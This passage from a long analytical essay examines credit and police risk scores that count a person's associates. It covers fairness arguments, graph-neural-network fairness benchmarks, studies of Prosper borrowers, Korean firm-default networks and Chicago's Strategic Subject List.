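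The penalty could be a burden even if nobody dropped a friend. The philosopher Sophia Moreau defends a right to deliberative freedom, roughly the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat certain of one's own traits as drawbacks. She argues in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* that violating this right is a way of failing to treat someone as an equal. Applying the idea to Nora stretches it, because her brother's debts are not a trait of hers. But she would have to consider her interest rate when deciding whether to stay in touch with him, and Ruth faces no such choice.

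The difference between Ruth's penalty and Nora's is better explained by what each would have to do to escape it than by how much control she had. Ruth would have to pay her bills on time, which is good for her and for the lender, while Nora would have to hide her tie to her brother or break it. Ruth could have paid on time and Nora cannot make her brother pay, but people choose their friends and do not choose their siblings. If control settled the matter, a penalty for a friend's default would be fairer than one for a brother's. By Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz's argument it is worse, because a friend is easier to abandon.

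Ruth can also wait out her own bad marks, because under American law most of them leave a credit report after seven years. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz point out that social scoring has no similar limit on ties, so an old classmate's bankruptcy could count against someone who left the neighbourhood decades ago.

Defenders can reply that other arrangements also charge people for their relationships. Their further claim, that a lender is entitled to consider anything that predicts repayment, is too strong. American law generally bars lenders from using medical information to decide who gets credit, although a terminal illness plainly bears on repayment, and bars health insurers from using genetic information in coverage decisions. These rules show that a society can reject an accurate signal, but they don't settle whether it should reject this one.

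Nora agreed to let the lender examine her affairs when she applied, but her brother did not agree to anything. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz consider this the more serious breach of privacy, because people who post for their friends do not expect a lender to read their posts. They concede that this argument would weaken if social scoring became common, because it rests on what people expect.

The proposed "right to be unnetworked" would ban the use of social information in credit decisions, with five exceptions: financial guarantees, legal requirements, special programmes for people without credit scores, fraud prevention, and cases where the applicant asks the lender to consider it. In the last case, the information could only help the applicant.

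That exception could undo much of the rule. Suppose all 900 applicants with no sibling in default ask the lender to check their siblings' records, and get the lower rate. The remaining 100 all have defaulting siblings, and the break-even charge for them is again $136.36. Nora would pay it without the lender seeing her brother's record. The lender can raise its standard rate without drawing an inference about anyone in particular. This weakens Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz's argument that people who do not opt in would not suffer because the lender would draw no negative inference about them.

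### Hardship that spreads through a network

A wider objection comes from danah boyd, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick's 2014 essay *The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination*. Madden, Gilman and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data*, whose co-authors include Levy and Marwick, apply it to poor Americans. Its premises are:

1. People's ties follow divisions in housing, schooling and work.
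2. A score that counts associates therefore marks some people down for living among the poor, whatever they do themselves.
3. Discrimination law protects listed traits such as race and sex, and poverty and position in a network are generally not among them.
4. So these scores can deepen disadvantage for people who have no legal remedy.

Madden and colleagues examined hiring, college admissions and policing, and found few legal protections against such treatment of low-income people. They also argue that people cannot simply stay offline, because schools, employers and benefit offices increasingly require them to use online services.

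In the credit model described earlier, one person's setback can lower the scores of people he has never met. Suppose c = 1 in the example of the person with three friends who don't know each other. One of the friends, Sam, loses his job, and his record drops from +1 to −1. If the lender used only people's own records, Sam's score would fall by 2 and nobody else's would change. With the network score, Sam loses 1.2, the friend in the middle loses 0.4, and the other two lose 0.2 each. The total loss is still 2, but two-fifths of it falls on people whose own payments have not changed.

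This objection applies to Ruth too. If she paid late because she was laid off, her score also makes credit more expensive for her because of hardship, and conventional scores already show racial gaps. But a penalty based on her own record does not extend to her associates.

Letting the penalty spread is unfair even when one person's troubles affect another's finances. Suppose Nora lends her brother money each month, so his troubles make her more likely to default. A lender that charges her more is responding to a fact about her finances, but it is also charging her more because she helps her brother, which leaves her less money to help him with. A lender worried about those transfers could look for them in her own bank account. Lenders could also rarely tell whether such influence exists, because ordinary lending data usually can't separate influence from similarity, as Shalizi and Thomas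 showed.

The strongest reply is that good records also raise friends' scores. If his friends' records are all +1, Sam scores −0.2 after losing his job, instead of the −1 that his own record alone would give him, so the network works like insurance. If their records were all −1, he would score −1 and the network would not help him. The objection therefore depends on its first premise. Network scores spread the effect of bad luck when people with steady incomes are friends with people without them. If the two groups live apart, someone who loses a job in a poor neighbourhood has few good records nearby to raise the score, while someone in a rich one has many.

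## Experiments with models that learn from networks

A graph neural network learns from past cases how much a neighbour's record should count, so nobody knows that weight in advance. Researchers measure the effect of the links by training two models on the same people, one with the links and one without.

### How message passing works

Each person starts with a list of numbers, such as income and missed payments. In every round, or layer, the model updates the list in two steps, which Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck*, write roughly as

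aᵢ = Aggregate(hⱼ for every neighbour j of person i)

new hᵢ = Combine(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Here hᵢ is person i's current list and aᵢ is a summary of the neighbours' lists, often their average. After the last layer, the model turns each list into a prediction.

Suppose Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Carl, but Ana and Carl have never met. Carl has missed four payments, and the others have missed none. Each person's starting number is their count of missed payments. In each round, everyone's new number is half their own number plus half the average of their neighbours' numbers.

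| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After one round | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After three rounds | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

The first round counts Carl's missed payments against Ben, and the second passes their effect through Ben to Ana. A model with L layers uses information about everyone within L steps of a person. With endless rounds, all three would end up with a value of 1, and the model could no longer distinguish Ana from Carl.

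Some designs prevent this by mixing each person's starting numbers back in at every round. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) uses one called APPNP. In most of its classification tests, a tenth of the weight in each round went to a person's starting numbers, and the rest to a mix of that person's current numbers and the neighbours'.

### Recovering a trait that was left out

A lender that deletes race from its data may still hold proxies for it. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of postal codes. Network links can make such proxies much stronger.

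Suppose a city has two racial groups of equal size, and 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second live on its east side. Guessing a person's race from their own address is right 60 per cent of the time. Now suppose that 80 per cent of everyone's friends belong to their own group. On average, 56 per cent of the friends of someone in the first group live in the east, compared with 44 per cent for the second group. If friends' addresses are otherwise unrelated, guessing from where most of a person's friends live is right about 73 per cent of the time for someone with 25 friends and 89 per cent for someone with 100. Averaging cancels out the noise in individual addresses, and message passing is largely a form of averaging.

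A model trained only to predict repayment will still use the signal of race if race was correlated with repayment in past cases. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* that more layers can strengthen this signal, and Zhang and colleagues argue that deleting the protected characteristic may therefore do little good.

### The same people with and without links

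The broadest comparison of these models is *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested ten methods for making them fairer on seven networks. One of its main measures is the group gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction, such as "good credit risk". For a graph neural network with no fairness correction, this gap ranged from 6.8 percentage points on a network of researchers to 32.4 on German credit data. But every model in the benchmark learned from links, so the results cannot show whether the links caused the gaps.

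*Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary neural network, which sees only each person's own data, with a standard graph neural network trained on the same people. The table gives the results for five data sets, averaged over five runs of each model. Its third and last columns are calculated from the paper's counts of links and people.

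| Data and groups | What a link means | Links within a group (expected by chance) | Accuracy, without → with links | Group gap, without → with links | Gap in actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, men and women | similar credit accounts | 80% (57%) | 71.4 → 71.5 | 7.3 → 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Credit card default, under and over 25 | similar spending and payments | 96% (84%) | 76.9 → 73.6 | 2.3 → 11.5 | 5.6 |
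| Bail, Black and white defendants | similar criminal records and demographics | 52% (50%) | 88.1 → 84.5 | 0.8 → 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Occupation, men and women | one follows the other on Twitter | 62% (50%) | 78.6 → 81.7 | 21.4 → 25.2 | 33.5 |
| Sport, Black and white athletes | one follows the other on Twitter | 83% (50%) | 66.9 → 95.2 | 30.4 → 81.1 | 85.5 |

Links widened the group gap in all five datasets, but the reasons differ. On the German data, they added almost nothing to accuracy and made the gap five times as large, far beyond the real difference between men and women in that sample. The equal-opportunity gap, which counts only people whose actual outcome was favourable, rose from 3 points to 29, so links made the model treat men and women who were equally good risks very differently. The pattern was similar but milder on the credit card data.

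On the sport data, the models predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball. About 92 per cent of the white athletes play baseball, against 7 per cent of the Black athletes, so any accurate model must have a large group gap in how often it predicts baseball. The model without links had a smaller group gap because it was often wrong. Adding links widened the group gap but cut the equal-opportunity gap from 9.0 points to 3.5, so the wider group gap does not indicate worse treatment here.

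Links had smaller effects on Pokec, a Slovak social network. In this dataset, links are friendships, groups are regions, and the model predicts a person's field of work. In two samples, using links raised accuracy by 4.2 and 2.7 points and widened the group gap by 2.0 and 1.3 points. In a dataset of 403 basketball players linked through Twitter, where the model predicted salaries, using links narrowed the group gap between American and foreign players from 4.0 points to 2.0 but widened the equal-opportunity gap.

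The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. For a standard graph neural network on the German data, Dong and colleagues report a gap of 32.4 points, Qian and colleagues 36.7, and Lu and colleagues only 6.5. On the credit card data, the gaps are 20.6, 11.5 and 3.5 points. The three teams used different networks, and their versions of the credit card data have about 201,000, 1.4 million and 137,000 links among the same 30,000 people. The size of the gap also depends on the rule for deciding when to stop training. When Qian and colleagues applied three published rules to one fairness method on the German data, the gap was 2.6, 8.2 and 5.6 points.

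### Links between strangers

Researchers built the German and credit card networks from ordinary tables of customers by linking those whose financial behaviour looked alike, so a link does not mean that two people know each other. The links come from information that a model without links already has. This explains why Qian and colleagues found that the ordinary neural network matched the graph model's accuracy on the German data and beat it on the credit card and bail data. They concluded that the links carry no meaningful extra information for prediction and may add noise that makes the gaps worse.

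Accuracy is also a poor measure for these data. Of the 1,000 German clients, 700 were good risks, so a lender that approved everybody would be right 70 per cent of the time and have a group gap of zero. On the credit card data, a model that predicted no defaults would be right 78 per cent of the time, more often than either model in the table.

Qian and colleagues then changed the networks to make the links useful. In the German network, they removed 4,000 links between men with different credit outcomes and added 2,500 between clients of the same sex with the same outcome. The graph model's accuracy rose from 71.5 to 82.1 per cent, but its gap was still 24.5 points. The changed networks give researchers a harder test for fairness repairs. The rise in accuracy does not show that lenders could gain as much from real ties, because the researchers chose the links using the outcomes the model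 had to predict.

These experiments show that links can widen group gaps even when each person's own data stay the same. This matters for lenders that group customers by behaviour, as American Express did with shoppers. But the experiments cannot show how much a borrower loses when a friend defaults, because the lending data in these benchmarks contain no social ties and the real social networks come with other tasks, such as predicting someone's job, sport or field of research.

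Larger lending data do not close this gap. Yang and Vasistha (2026), in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, built a network of 31 million items from the records of Home Credit, a consumer lender, with 307,511 labelled loan applications. The network links each customer to their own earlier loans and payments. Their best graph model had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid) of 0.751, below the 0.769 of boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables. Adding what the graph model had learned to the trees raised the AUC to 0.782. A graph model can therefore improve a good credit score, but here the gain came from the structure of borrowers' own histories. Yang and Vasistha did not compare the fairness of their graph models with that of models without links.

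### What the repairs cost

One common repair aims to hide the protected characteristic. A method called FairGNN trains a second model to predict each person's group from the lists that message passing produces, and trains the main model to make those predictions fail. In tests by Qian and colleagues, this cut the German gap from 36.7 points to 1.8 and lowered accuracy only from 71.5 to 69.8 per cent. But AUC fell from 73.8 to 62.5 on a scale of 100, and a lender would get about the same accuracy and gap by approving everyone.

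On one of the Pokec samples, FairGNN halved the gap, from 4.8 points to 2.4, but lowered accuracy from 69.4 to 66.0 per cent. The model without links had a gap of 2.8 points and an accuracy of 65.2 per cent, so FairGNN lost most of the accuracy that the friendship links had added. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) reports a better result for FairGNN on Compas, a set of records of American defendants. FairGNN was as accurate as an ordinary neural network, at about 67 per cent, and had a gap of 13.0 points, compared with 20.4 for the ordinary network.

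FairWalk instead reweights neighbours in DeepWalk, a method that moves at random from person to person along the links and treats people who appear on the same walks as similar. If someone has nine friends in their own group and one outside it, a DeepWalk walk moves from them to the outsider one time in ten. FairWalk gives both groups of friends an equal chance, so the walk moves to the outsider half the time. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, this cut the gap on one Pokec sample from 5.5 points to 0.6 and lowered AUC only from 66.5 to 64.9. On the bail data, however, it lowered AUC by 15 points and cut the gap by less than 2.

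Other methods edit the links. In the same benchmark, FairEdit reduced the gap on the credit card data from 20.6 points to 2.0 with almost no loss in AUC, but on the German data AUC fell from 67.4 to 56.3. FairEdit also ran out of memory on the four largest networks, which is a serious limitation for a lender with millions of customers.

Lu and colleagues remove links more selectively. They pick out links between two people of the same group that involve a very well-connected person or form part of a triangle of friends. Their model drops some of these links at random and gives the others less weight. Training also penalizes differences between the two groups' average predictions. On each of five data sets, the model's group gaps were between 1.1 and 3.4 points, and it was more accurate than a standard graph neural network.

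In Lu and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement on the lending and income data seems to come from the training penalty, which pushes the model to equalise the groups. They credit the targeted filtering of harmful links, but it seems to have contributed little on those data sets. When they removed one part at a time, the gap on the personal income data rose from 3.4 points to 21.8 without the penalty and fell to 2.9 without the filtering. Filtering the same number of links at random gave a slightly smaller gap than targeted filtering on four of the five data sets. Targeting helped much only on the small network of basketball players, where the gap was 2.3 points, against 7.4 with random filtering.

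Kariotakis and Konar equalise the groups during message passing. After every round they add the overall average to each person's list and subtract the average of that person's group, which leaves all groups with the same average. Their results without and with this step were:

| Data | Accuracy | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 80.9 → 80.8 | 3.5 → 0.4 |
| Bail | 67.1 → 66.8 | 18.4 → 3.5 |
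| Pokec, first sample | 67.6 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 0.7 |
| Pokec, second sample | 67.7 → 67.3 | 6.6 → 0.2 |

Accuracy never falls by more than 0.4 points. But accuracy on the bail data was low to begin with, since Qian and colleagues reached 88 per cent without any links, though in a different set-up. The correction also did more harm in a test that predicted a quantity instead of a yes or no, where the average error on the German data rose by about a fifth. Kariotakis and Konar show in a simplified case why the correction should be applied in every round. A single correction at the end ignores the network, and almost all the loss of accuracy falls on the smaller group.

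This repair would leave a penalty for associates in place. It shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, so the difference between any two members does not change. If message passing has ranked a woman with defaulting friends below another woman with the same record, she will still rank lower afterwards. The method also needs each person's group to make a prediction, while Lu and colleagues use group membership only in training.

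### One person and a few friends

Most of these experiments evaluate a model by comparing groups. Equal approval rates can hide a penalty for associates, as with the lender that refused anyone with a defaulting brother or sister. The equal-opportunity gap can also fail to show it. If two groups have the same number of good borrowers, and the model denies loans to ten good borrowers in each group because of their friends' records, the gap does not change.

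Individual fairness is the obvious place to look for a better measure. It requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, give the standard definition, which says that for every pair of people i and j

difference between their predictions ≤ L × difference between the people

where L is a fixed number. Whether this rule catches a penalty for associates depends on what counts as a difference between people. Take Nora, whose brother defaulted, and another woman with an identical payment record and no defaulting relative. If only their own records count, the difference between them is zero, so their scores must be equal and any penalty for the brother breaks the rule. If relatives' records count too, the two women differ and the rule allows a lower score for Nora. The mathematics does not settle this. Whoever supplies the similarity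 scores does.

Some ways of choosing who counts as similar would even make guilt by association look like an improvement in fairness. A common measure of unfairness multiplies the squared difference between two people's predictions by their similarity, then adds up the results for all pairs. Suppose an auditor counts linked people as similar and treats the numbers for Ana, Ben and Carl as their predictions. Counting each pair once, the unfairness is 16 at the start, 2 after one round and 0.5 after two, so by this measure the model becomes fairer while Carl's missed payments spread to Ben and Ana.

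The measure also adds up everybody's differences, so the total can be low even when a few people are treated badly, and a model that gives everyone the same score gets a perfect result. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, InFoRM, which trains a model to reduce this total, cut it from about 13,000 to 52 on the credit card data with no loss of AUC. On the smaller network of researchers, AUC fell from 82.2 to 69.8.

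Earlier methods of this kind need a similarity score for every pair of people, which Salganik and colleagues point out is often unrealistic because computing the scores for a large network takes too long and experts' judgements are expensive. Their method starts from scores for some pairs and predicts which other people are alike. On six networks it improved individual fairness while accuracy stayed high. Their method is more practical, but somebody still has to decide whether to treat a person's friends as one of that person's own characteristics.

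*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (April 2025) described research on the subject as at an early stage, with few studies and no work devoted to testing these models for fairness. Existing methods train models to treat similar people alike. None of the experiments here measured how a person's prediction changes when only their friends' records change, which is what someone like Nora would need to know.

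## Studies of real borrowers and their contacts

The lending data in those benchmarks contained no real ties between people. Only a few researchers have had records of both loans and real links between borrowers, and several of them used Prosper.com, an American website that opened in 2006 where people lend money to one another. Borrowers posted listings with the amount they wanted and the highest interest rate they would accept, and lenders bid to fund portions as small as $50. Lenders saw a credit grade and some of the borrower's credit history, but not the borrower's name. Members could also list each other as friends, join groups and endorse a friend's listing.

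### Friends who put money in

Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan (2013), in *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep*, found that Prosper borrowers with friends on the site were more likely to get a loan, paid lower interest and defaulted less often. A working version of the study, *Social Networks as Signaling Mechanisms* (2009), covers 205,132 listings from January 2007 to May 2008, of which 16,500 became loans. It ranks friends by level of commitment, from lowest to highest: those with no role on the site, those Prosper had verified as lenders, those who bid on the borrower's listing, and those whose bids won.

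The number of friends predicted little. In general, the more a friend had committed, the better the borrower did, even after Lin and colleagues controlled for standard credit variables. Borrowers did worse when they had several friends who were lenders but did not bid on their loan. This is the closest the study comes to finding a penalty for associates, and it does not depend on the friends' own debts, so a friend with a perfect credit record who did not bid could still count against the borrower.

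Freedman and Jin (2014), in *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, studied the same site and found a less favorable result. Their sample has 293,808 listings from June 2006 to July 2008, and they followed the 25,008 resulting loans for the full three years. Borrowers with social ties were again more likely to get a loan and paid lower rates, but most of them were also more likely to pay late or default. The exception was borrowers with a friend who had both endorsed the listing and put money into the loan, who repaid consistently better.

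Both studies find that money from a friend is a good sign, but they differ on the value of other ties. Freedman and Jin looked at groups and friends together, and their sample starts seven months earlier, when Prosper was still paying group leaders for every loan a member obtained. They also judged each tie by the lender's return, which accounts for the lower interest rate as well as missed payments.

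A friend's money could help predict repayment because the friend knows the borrower, or because people try harder to repay a friend. Both explanations require the friend to take part. Neither study tested a score that reads friends' credit records without their involvement, as the Facebook patent proposed, and Freedman and Jin advise caution about drawing credit information from online ties. Prosper lenders made up their own minds, and nobody computed a score with and without friends, so there is no figure for the share of applicants whose score fell when friends were included.

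### A social score and 19,519 changed predictions

Li, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness of Classification Using Users' Social Relationships in Online Peer-To-Peer Lending*, did compute such a score, and they checked how it affected individual loans. Their Prosper data doesn't include friendships, so they linked two members whenever one had lent to the other. A borrower's "friends" were therefore mostly the strangers who had funded the loan. More than nine in ten lenders had never borrowed on the site.

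They took the formula for the score from Wei and colleagues' work. With the settings they chose, it simplifies to

odds of being a good risk = own record × 1.19^(good neighbours − bad neighbours)

where "own record" is 1.5 for a borrower whose loans mostly went well and 0.67 for anyone else. The score is these odds turned into a probability. A good borrower with equal numbers of good and bad neighbours scores 0.60, and one with three more bad neighbours than good scores 0.47. The difference between a good and a bad record of one's own is worth less than five neighbours, so a borrower with many links can easily outweigh their own history. Of the 80 borrowers with a score of 1, the maximum, 22 had bad records.

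When the researchers added this score to the loan's amount, interest rates and credit grade, the accuracy of three standard models rose from 70–75 per cent to 87–92 per cent. Much of this gain probably comes from how they split the data. Each row is one lender's contribution to a loan, and there are about 40 rows for every borrower. The researchers assigned 80 per cent of the rows to training at random, so most loans must have appeared in both the training and the test data. The score includes the borrower's own record, which depends on how their loans ended. A model could therefore learn how a loan ended from the training rows and identify the same borrower in the test rows by the exact value of the score.

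The results look like this kind of recognition. In one set of 56 rows with identical amounts, rates and grades, all three models predicted low risk before they saw the social score. After seeing it, they moved 33 of the rows to high risk, including some with a score of 1, but left a row with a score of 0.90 at low risk. A model that penalised people for bad company would do the opposite. The labels are also odd, because the researchers counted loans that borrowers were still repaying on schedule as high risk. The file has 1,048,575 rows, exactly the number that fit on an Excel sheet below a header, so it may be a truncated copy.

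The study is more useful for its method. The researchers kept each loan's other data fixed and recorded how often the prediction flipped when they swapped its counts of good and bad neighbours, halved both, or doubled both. On average, 7 predictions in 100 changed. The paper reports 3 in 100 for swapping, 7 for halving and 11 for doubling, but its discussion describes swapping as having the largest effect and doubling the smallest, so only the average is usable.

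Adding the social score changed the predictions of all three models for 19,519 rows. If all of these rows belong to the test data, that is about 9 per cent of it. Li, Ning and colleagues do not report how many moved to high risk and how many to low. Their examples include moves in both directions. In another set of 21 rows that were all high risk at first, 10 moved to low risk. The file has no information on race or sex, so nobody can tell from it whether the people who lost out came mostly from one group.

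### Phone records and people without credit histories

Phone calls are a more natural link between people than loans from strangers. In 2019, María Óskarsdóttir and co-authors combined the call records of credit card applicants with their bank account data. They built a network of who called whom, spread the influence of past defaulters through it, and used the results in scorecards. Adding call data to the traditional data made the scorecards more accurate, and the most profitable scorecard used only call data. These results are for whole scorecards, so they don't show how many applicants scored lower because of the people they called.

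Call records show how someone uses a phone and whom they talk to. Björkegren and Grissen (2017) studied the first kind of information in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*. They matched the phone behaviour of a South American telecom company's customers to their repayment of credit from the company. The fifth of customers their method rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest. Among people with short credit histories, the method predicted default better than models based on credit bureau data, including when they tested it on a different period. It did about as well among people with no credit history, whom a bureau model could not score.

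This is the best evidence here for the argument from financial inclusion, but it concerns borrowers' own behaviour and does not show that their contacts' defaults would add anything.

Better prediction also does not necessarily lead to more lending. In *Fairness and Accountability for Algorithms in Financial Services*, a report for American credit unions, Wrapp and Maurer (2020) describe the promise of the new scores as pricing the risk of people whom lenders now exclude. Lenders will charge some of those people a high price and refuse others based on better information. Wrapp and Maurer point out that credit unions have long reached such customers more simply, by making small loans without a credit check to members in good standing.

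### Firms that trade with each other

The most detailed recent evidence concerns firms. *DefaultGNN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used electronic tax invoices from South Korea, which record who sold to whom and for how much. The data for each year from 2018 to 2023 cover 421,000 to 985,000 firms and 14 million to 55 million links between them. The task was to predict which firms would default in the following year, and between 0.8 and 1.5 per cent did.

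Firms that traded with a partner that had defaulted in the past year were more likely to default in the next year, whether the partner was a customer or a supplier. The association was much stronger when a transaction with the partner made up at least half of the firm's trade that month.

DefaultGNN therefore contains two graph neural networks. One treats each firm as a seller, at risk from customers who do not pay, and the other treats it as a buyer, at risk from suppliers who do not deliver. Both give larger trading partners more weight. A further step sets how much each network counts for each firm.

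Kim and colleagues measured accuracy as 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the 2021 data, a logistic regression on firms' own attributes scored 0.41, a standard graph neural network 0.54 and DefaultGNN 0.58. Among firms that had never defaulted, DefaultGNN scored 0.47 and the regression 0.29. The regression was a weak baseline, however, because it used little more than a firm's sector, tax category, recent default, and total sales and purchases.

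When the researchers gave the logistic regression a count of each firm's defaulted partners, its score changed by less than 0.01 in every year. DefaultGNN must therefore be using more than that count, such as the size of each partner's trade or the kinds of firms a company deals with.

### How the approval figures came about

The researchers also tested the model against a real credit score, which is a fairer comparison. Techfin Ratings, a Korean credit rating agency that employs two of the authors and helped to fund the work, already rates firms with a logistic regression on financial and operational data. The test went as follows:

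1. Train a second logistic regression on two inputs, Techfin's existing score and DefaultGNN's prediction.
2. Apply a risk threshold to each model's scores and count every firm below it as approved.
3. Compare how many firms each model approves, and how many of the approved firms default.

| | Approved with existing score | Approved with network score added | Default rate among approved firms |
|---|---|---|---|
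| 1,166,927 companies | 51.57% | 58.52% | 0.41% → 0.41% |
| 197,397 sole proprietors | 36.13% | 47.24% | 0.14% → 0.11% |

The gains of 6.95 and 11.11 percentage points amount to about 81,000 more companies and 22,000 more sole proprietors. The lender would have approved nearly a third more sole proprietors, yet their total number of defaults would have stayed at about 100.

These approvals are simulated. Any lender can approve more firms by accepting more risk, so the comparison depends on the default rates in the last column. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the thresholds. It describes the test data as unseen, but the test period begins in 2018 and overlaps with the network model's training period, 2018 to 2020.

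The gains are also net figures. The table would look the same if 20,000 companies had lost their approval and 101,000 had gained one. Some firms must have scored worse, since the model is partly meant to identify those with troubled partners, but Kim and colleagues don't report how many. In one case study, the model used a default two links away from a firm to predict correctly that the firm would fail, but it might have given the same warning about a healthy firm with the same connection.

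A customer's bankruptcy can directly cause a firm to lose money, whereas a friend's bankruptcy normally costs a loan applicant nothing. If the customer provided half of the firm's sales, the firm may be left with unpaid invoices and too little cash for its own bills. A lender can also see the size of each trading link in the invoice data and give minor customers little weight. Finding more customers also makes a firm safer, while dropping a friend usually doesn't make an applicant safer.

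The Korean data do not prove that partners' defaults cause the failures, though. Kim and colleagues write that risk "propagates" through the network, but two firms that trade together may both fail because demand for their products has collapsed. The distinction between people and firms is also not always clear. A sole proprietor's business is one person's livelihood, so refusing it credit because of somebody else's default affects that person directly.

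### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In Freedman and Jin's sample, Prosper's lenders funded 8.5 per cent of listings, and nobody knows whether the people behind the other 268,800 would have repaid. This is a serious problem for research on associates, because the lenders chose borrowers partly by their social ties.

Suppose 100 applicants have friends on the site and 100 do not. In each group, 50 are strong applicants with a 5 per cent chance of default and 50 are weak ones with a 25 per cent chance, so having friends does not predict default. Lenders can tell the strong from the weak by details in the listings that no data set records, but they also trust people with friends. They fund every strong applicant, half of the weak ones with friends and none of the weak ones without. Of the 75 funded borrowers with friends, 11.7 per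 cent will default, compared with 5 per cent of the 50 without. A model trained on these loans would learn to rate people with friends as riskier.

Freedman and Jin think that Prosper's lenders overrated social ties, so something like this may explain their results. Their finding is sound for the loans that lenders made, but it doesn't show how much weight a new lender with different rules for choosing borrowers should give to a borrower's friends. The study of the telecom company's customers has the same limit, because all of them had already received credit.

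This problem dates back to the beginning of statistical credit scoring. Wrapp and Maurer describe a 1941 study by America's National Bureau of Economic Research that derived some of the first rating formulas from 7,200 loans, all of which lenders had already decided to make. Lenddo's early loans to people it expected to default got around the problem, but they were expensive. The Korean study is less affected because its defaults come from a rating agency's records on hundreds of thousands of firms, not from one lender's customers. Even so, a firm that cannot borrow has fewer debts to default on.

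Once a lender starts using associates' records, its own data will make the penalty harder to correct. If it refuses Nora because of her brother, it never learns that she would have repaid. The people with defaulting relatives who do get loans will have some other strength, and the lender will have less and less evidence about the rest. To check whether the penalty is still accurate, it would have to approve some applicants its model rejects.

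### Ties made for the lender

People can also create or change ties once those ties affect their chances of a loan. Prosper paid group leaders about $12 whenever a member got a loan, which gave them a reason to recruit borrowers without checking them. Some groups grew to more than 10,000 members. Prosper ended these payments in September 2007. It also paid members $25 when a friend they had brought in first lent money and $50 when the friend first borrowed. Existing members needed only each other's email addresses and consent to become friends.

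Even a friend's bid, the most reliable signal on the site, could be manipulated. Two friends who both wanted loans could each put $200 into the other's. Neither would be any poorer, but both listings would show that a friend had invested. Freedman and Jin identify such mutual bids as one reason lenders found it hard to recognise good borrowers.

This response differs from the one in Wei and colleagues' model, where people become choosier about friends. On Prosper, ties were very easy to make and lenders tended to reward them, so people had little reason to be choosy.

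Freedman and Jin found that lenders adapted too. Those who had lost money on listings with misleading social ties learned to avoid such listings, and lenders also learned from the losses of other members of their groups. The meaning of a tie therefore changed within about two years, along with the site's rules and its members' habits. A model trained on Prosper's first year of loans would have learned how people behaved while group leaders were paid to recruit them, and applied those patterns to borrowers who joined after the payments stopped.

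## Police and court risk scores that count associates

Police forces already hold some information about who knows whom, because arrest records show which people officers arrested together, whereas lenders have to buy or infer it. Police in Chicago and London have used such links, among other information, to list people at risk of violence. American courts have used questionnaires that ask about a defendant's friends and relatives. A bad score can lead to more police attention, a harsher charge or stricter supervision.

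### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

From 2012 the Chicago police used a series of six models to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built them, with the help of $3.8 million in federal grants. The first version scored people entirely on their associates. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, describe its only two inputs:

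- **First-degree links:** the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims.
- **Second-degree links:** the number of later homicide victims who were one step further away, having been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the subject.

The model counted links from the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. It ignored the subject's own record of violence. A man once arrested with a friend for trespassing gained a link if someone later killed the friend. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the model put the odds of being killed at thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues suspected that these figures came more from the shape of the fitted curve than from real danger. The developers capped the score at "500+".

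Police staff then combined the scores with their own intelligence to choose 426 people for the first list, which came out in March 2013. District commanders received the names with almost no instruction on what to do about them. The evaluators watched 48 presentations by commanders at police management meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it.

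The evaluators could form a comparison group because staff had left some people with high scores off the list. The group came from 17,754 other people with arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim. Saunders and colleagues weighted it to closely match the listed people on age, race, arrest history and earlier contact with the police, then adjusted for remaining differences in risk score. The weighted group provided only as much statistical information as 273 people would, so the study could have missed small effects. The table shows how many people in each part of the city were killed in the year after the list came out.

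| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% |
| Linked to an earlier victim, not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Arrested before, no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | almost 2 million | 85 | under 0.01% |

The links were informative, since people with a link who were not on the list were about twelve times as likely to be killed as people with an arrest record and no link. But 338 of the 405 victims had no link, and 423 of the 426 people on the list survived the year. The scores were also weak at ranking linked people. People on the list had an average score of 269, against 30 for other linked people, but were killed only about twice as often, and that comparison rests on three deaths among those listed.

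The list did not measurably improve safety. Saunders and colleagues found that listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than unlisted people, after adjusting for differences between the two groups. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list appeared, but the model that estimated this fall showed a similar one when the evaluators set the list's start date to any of the six months before.

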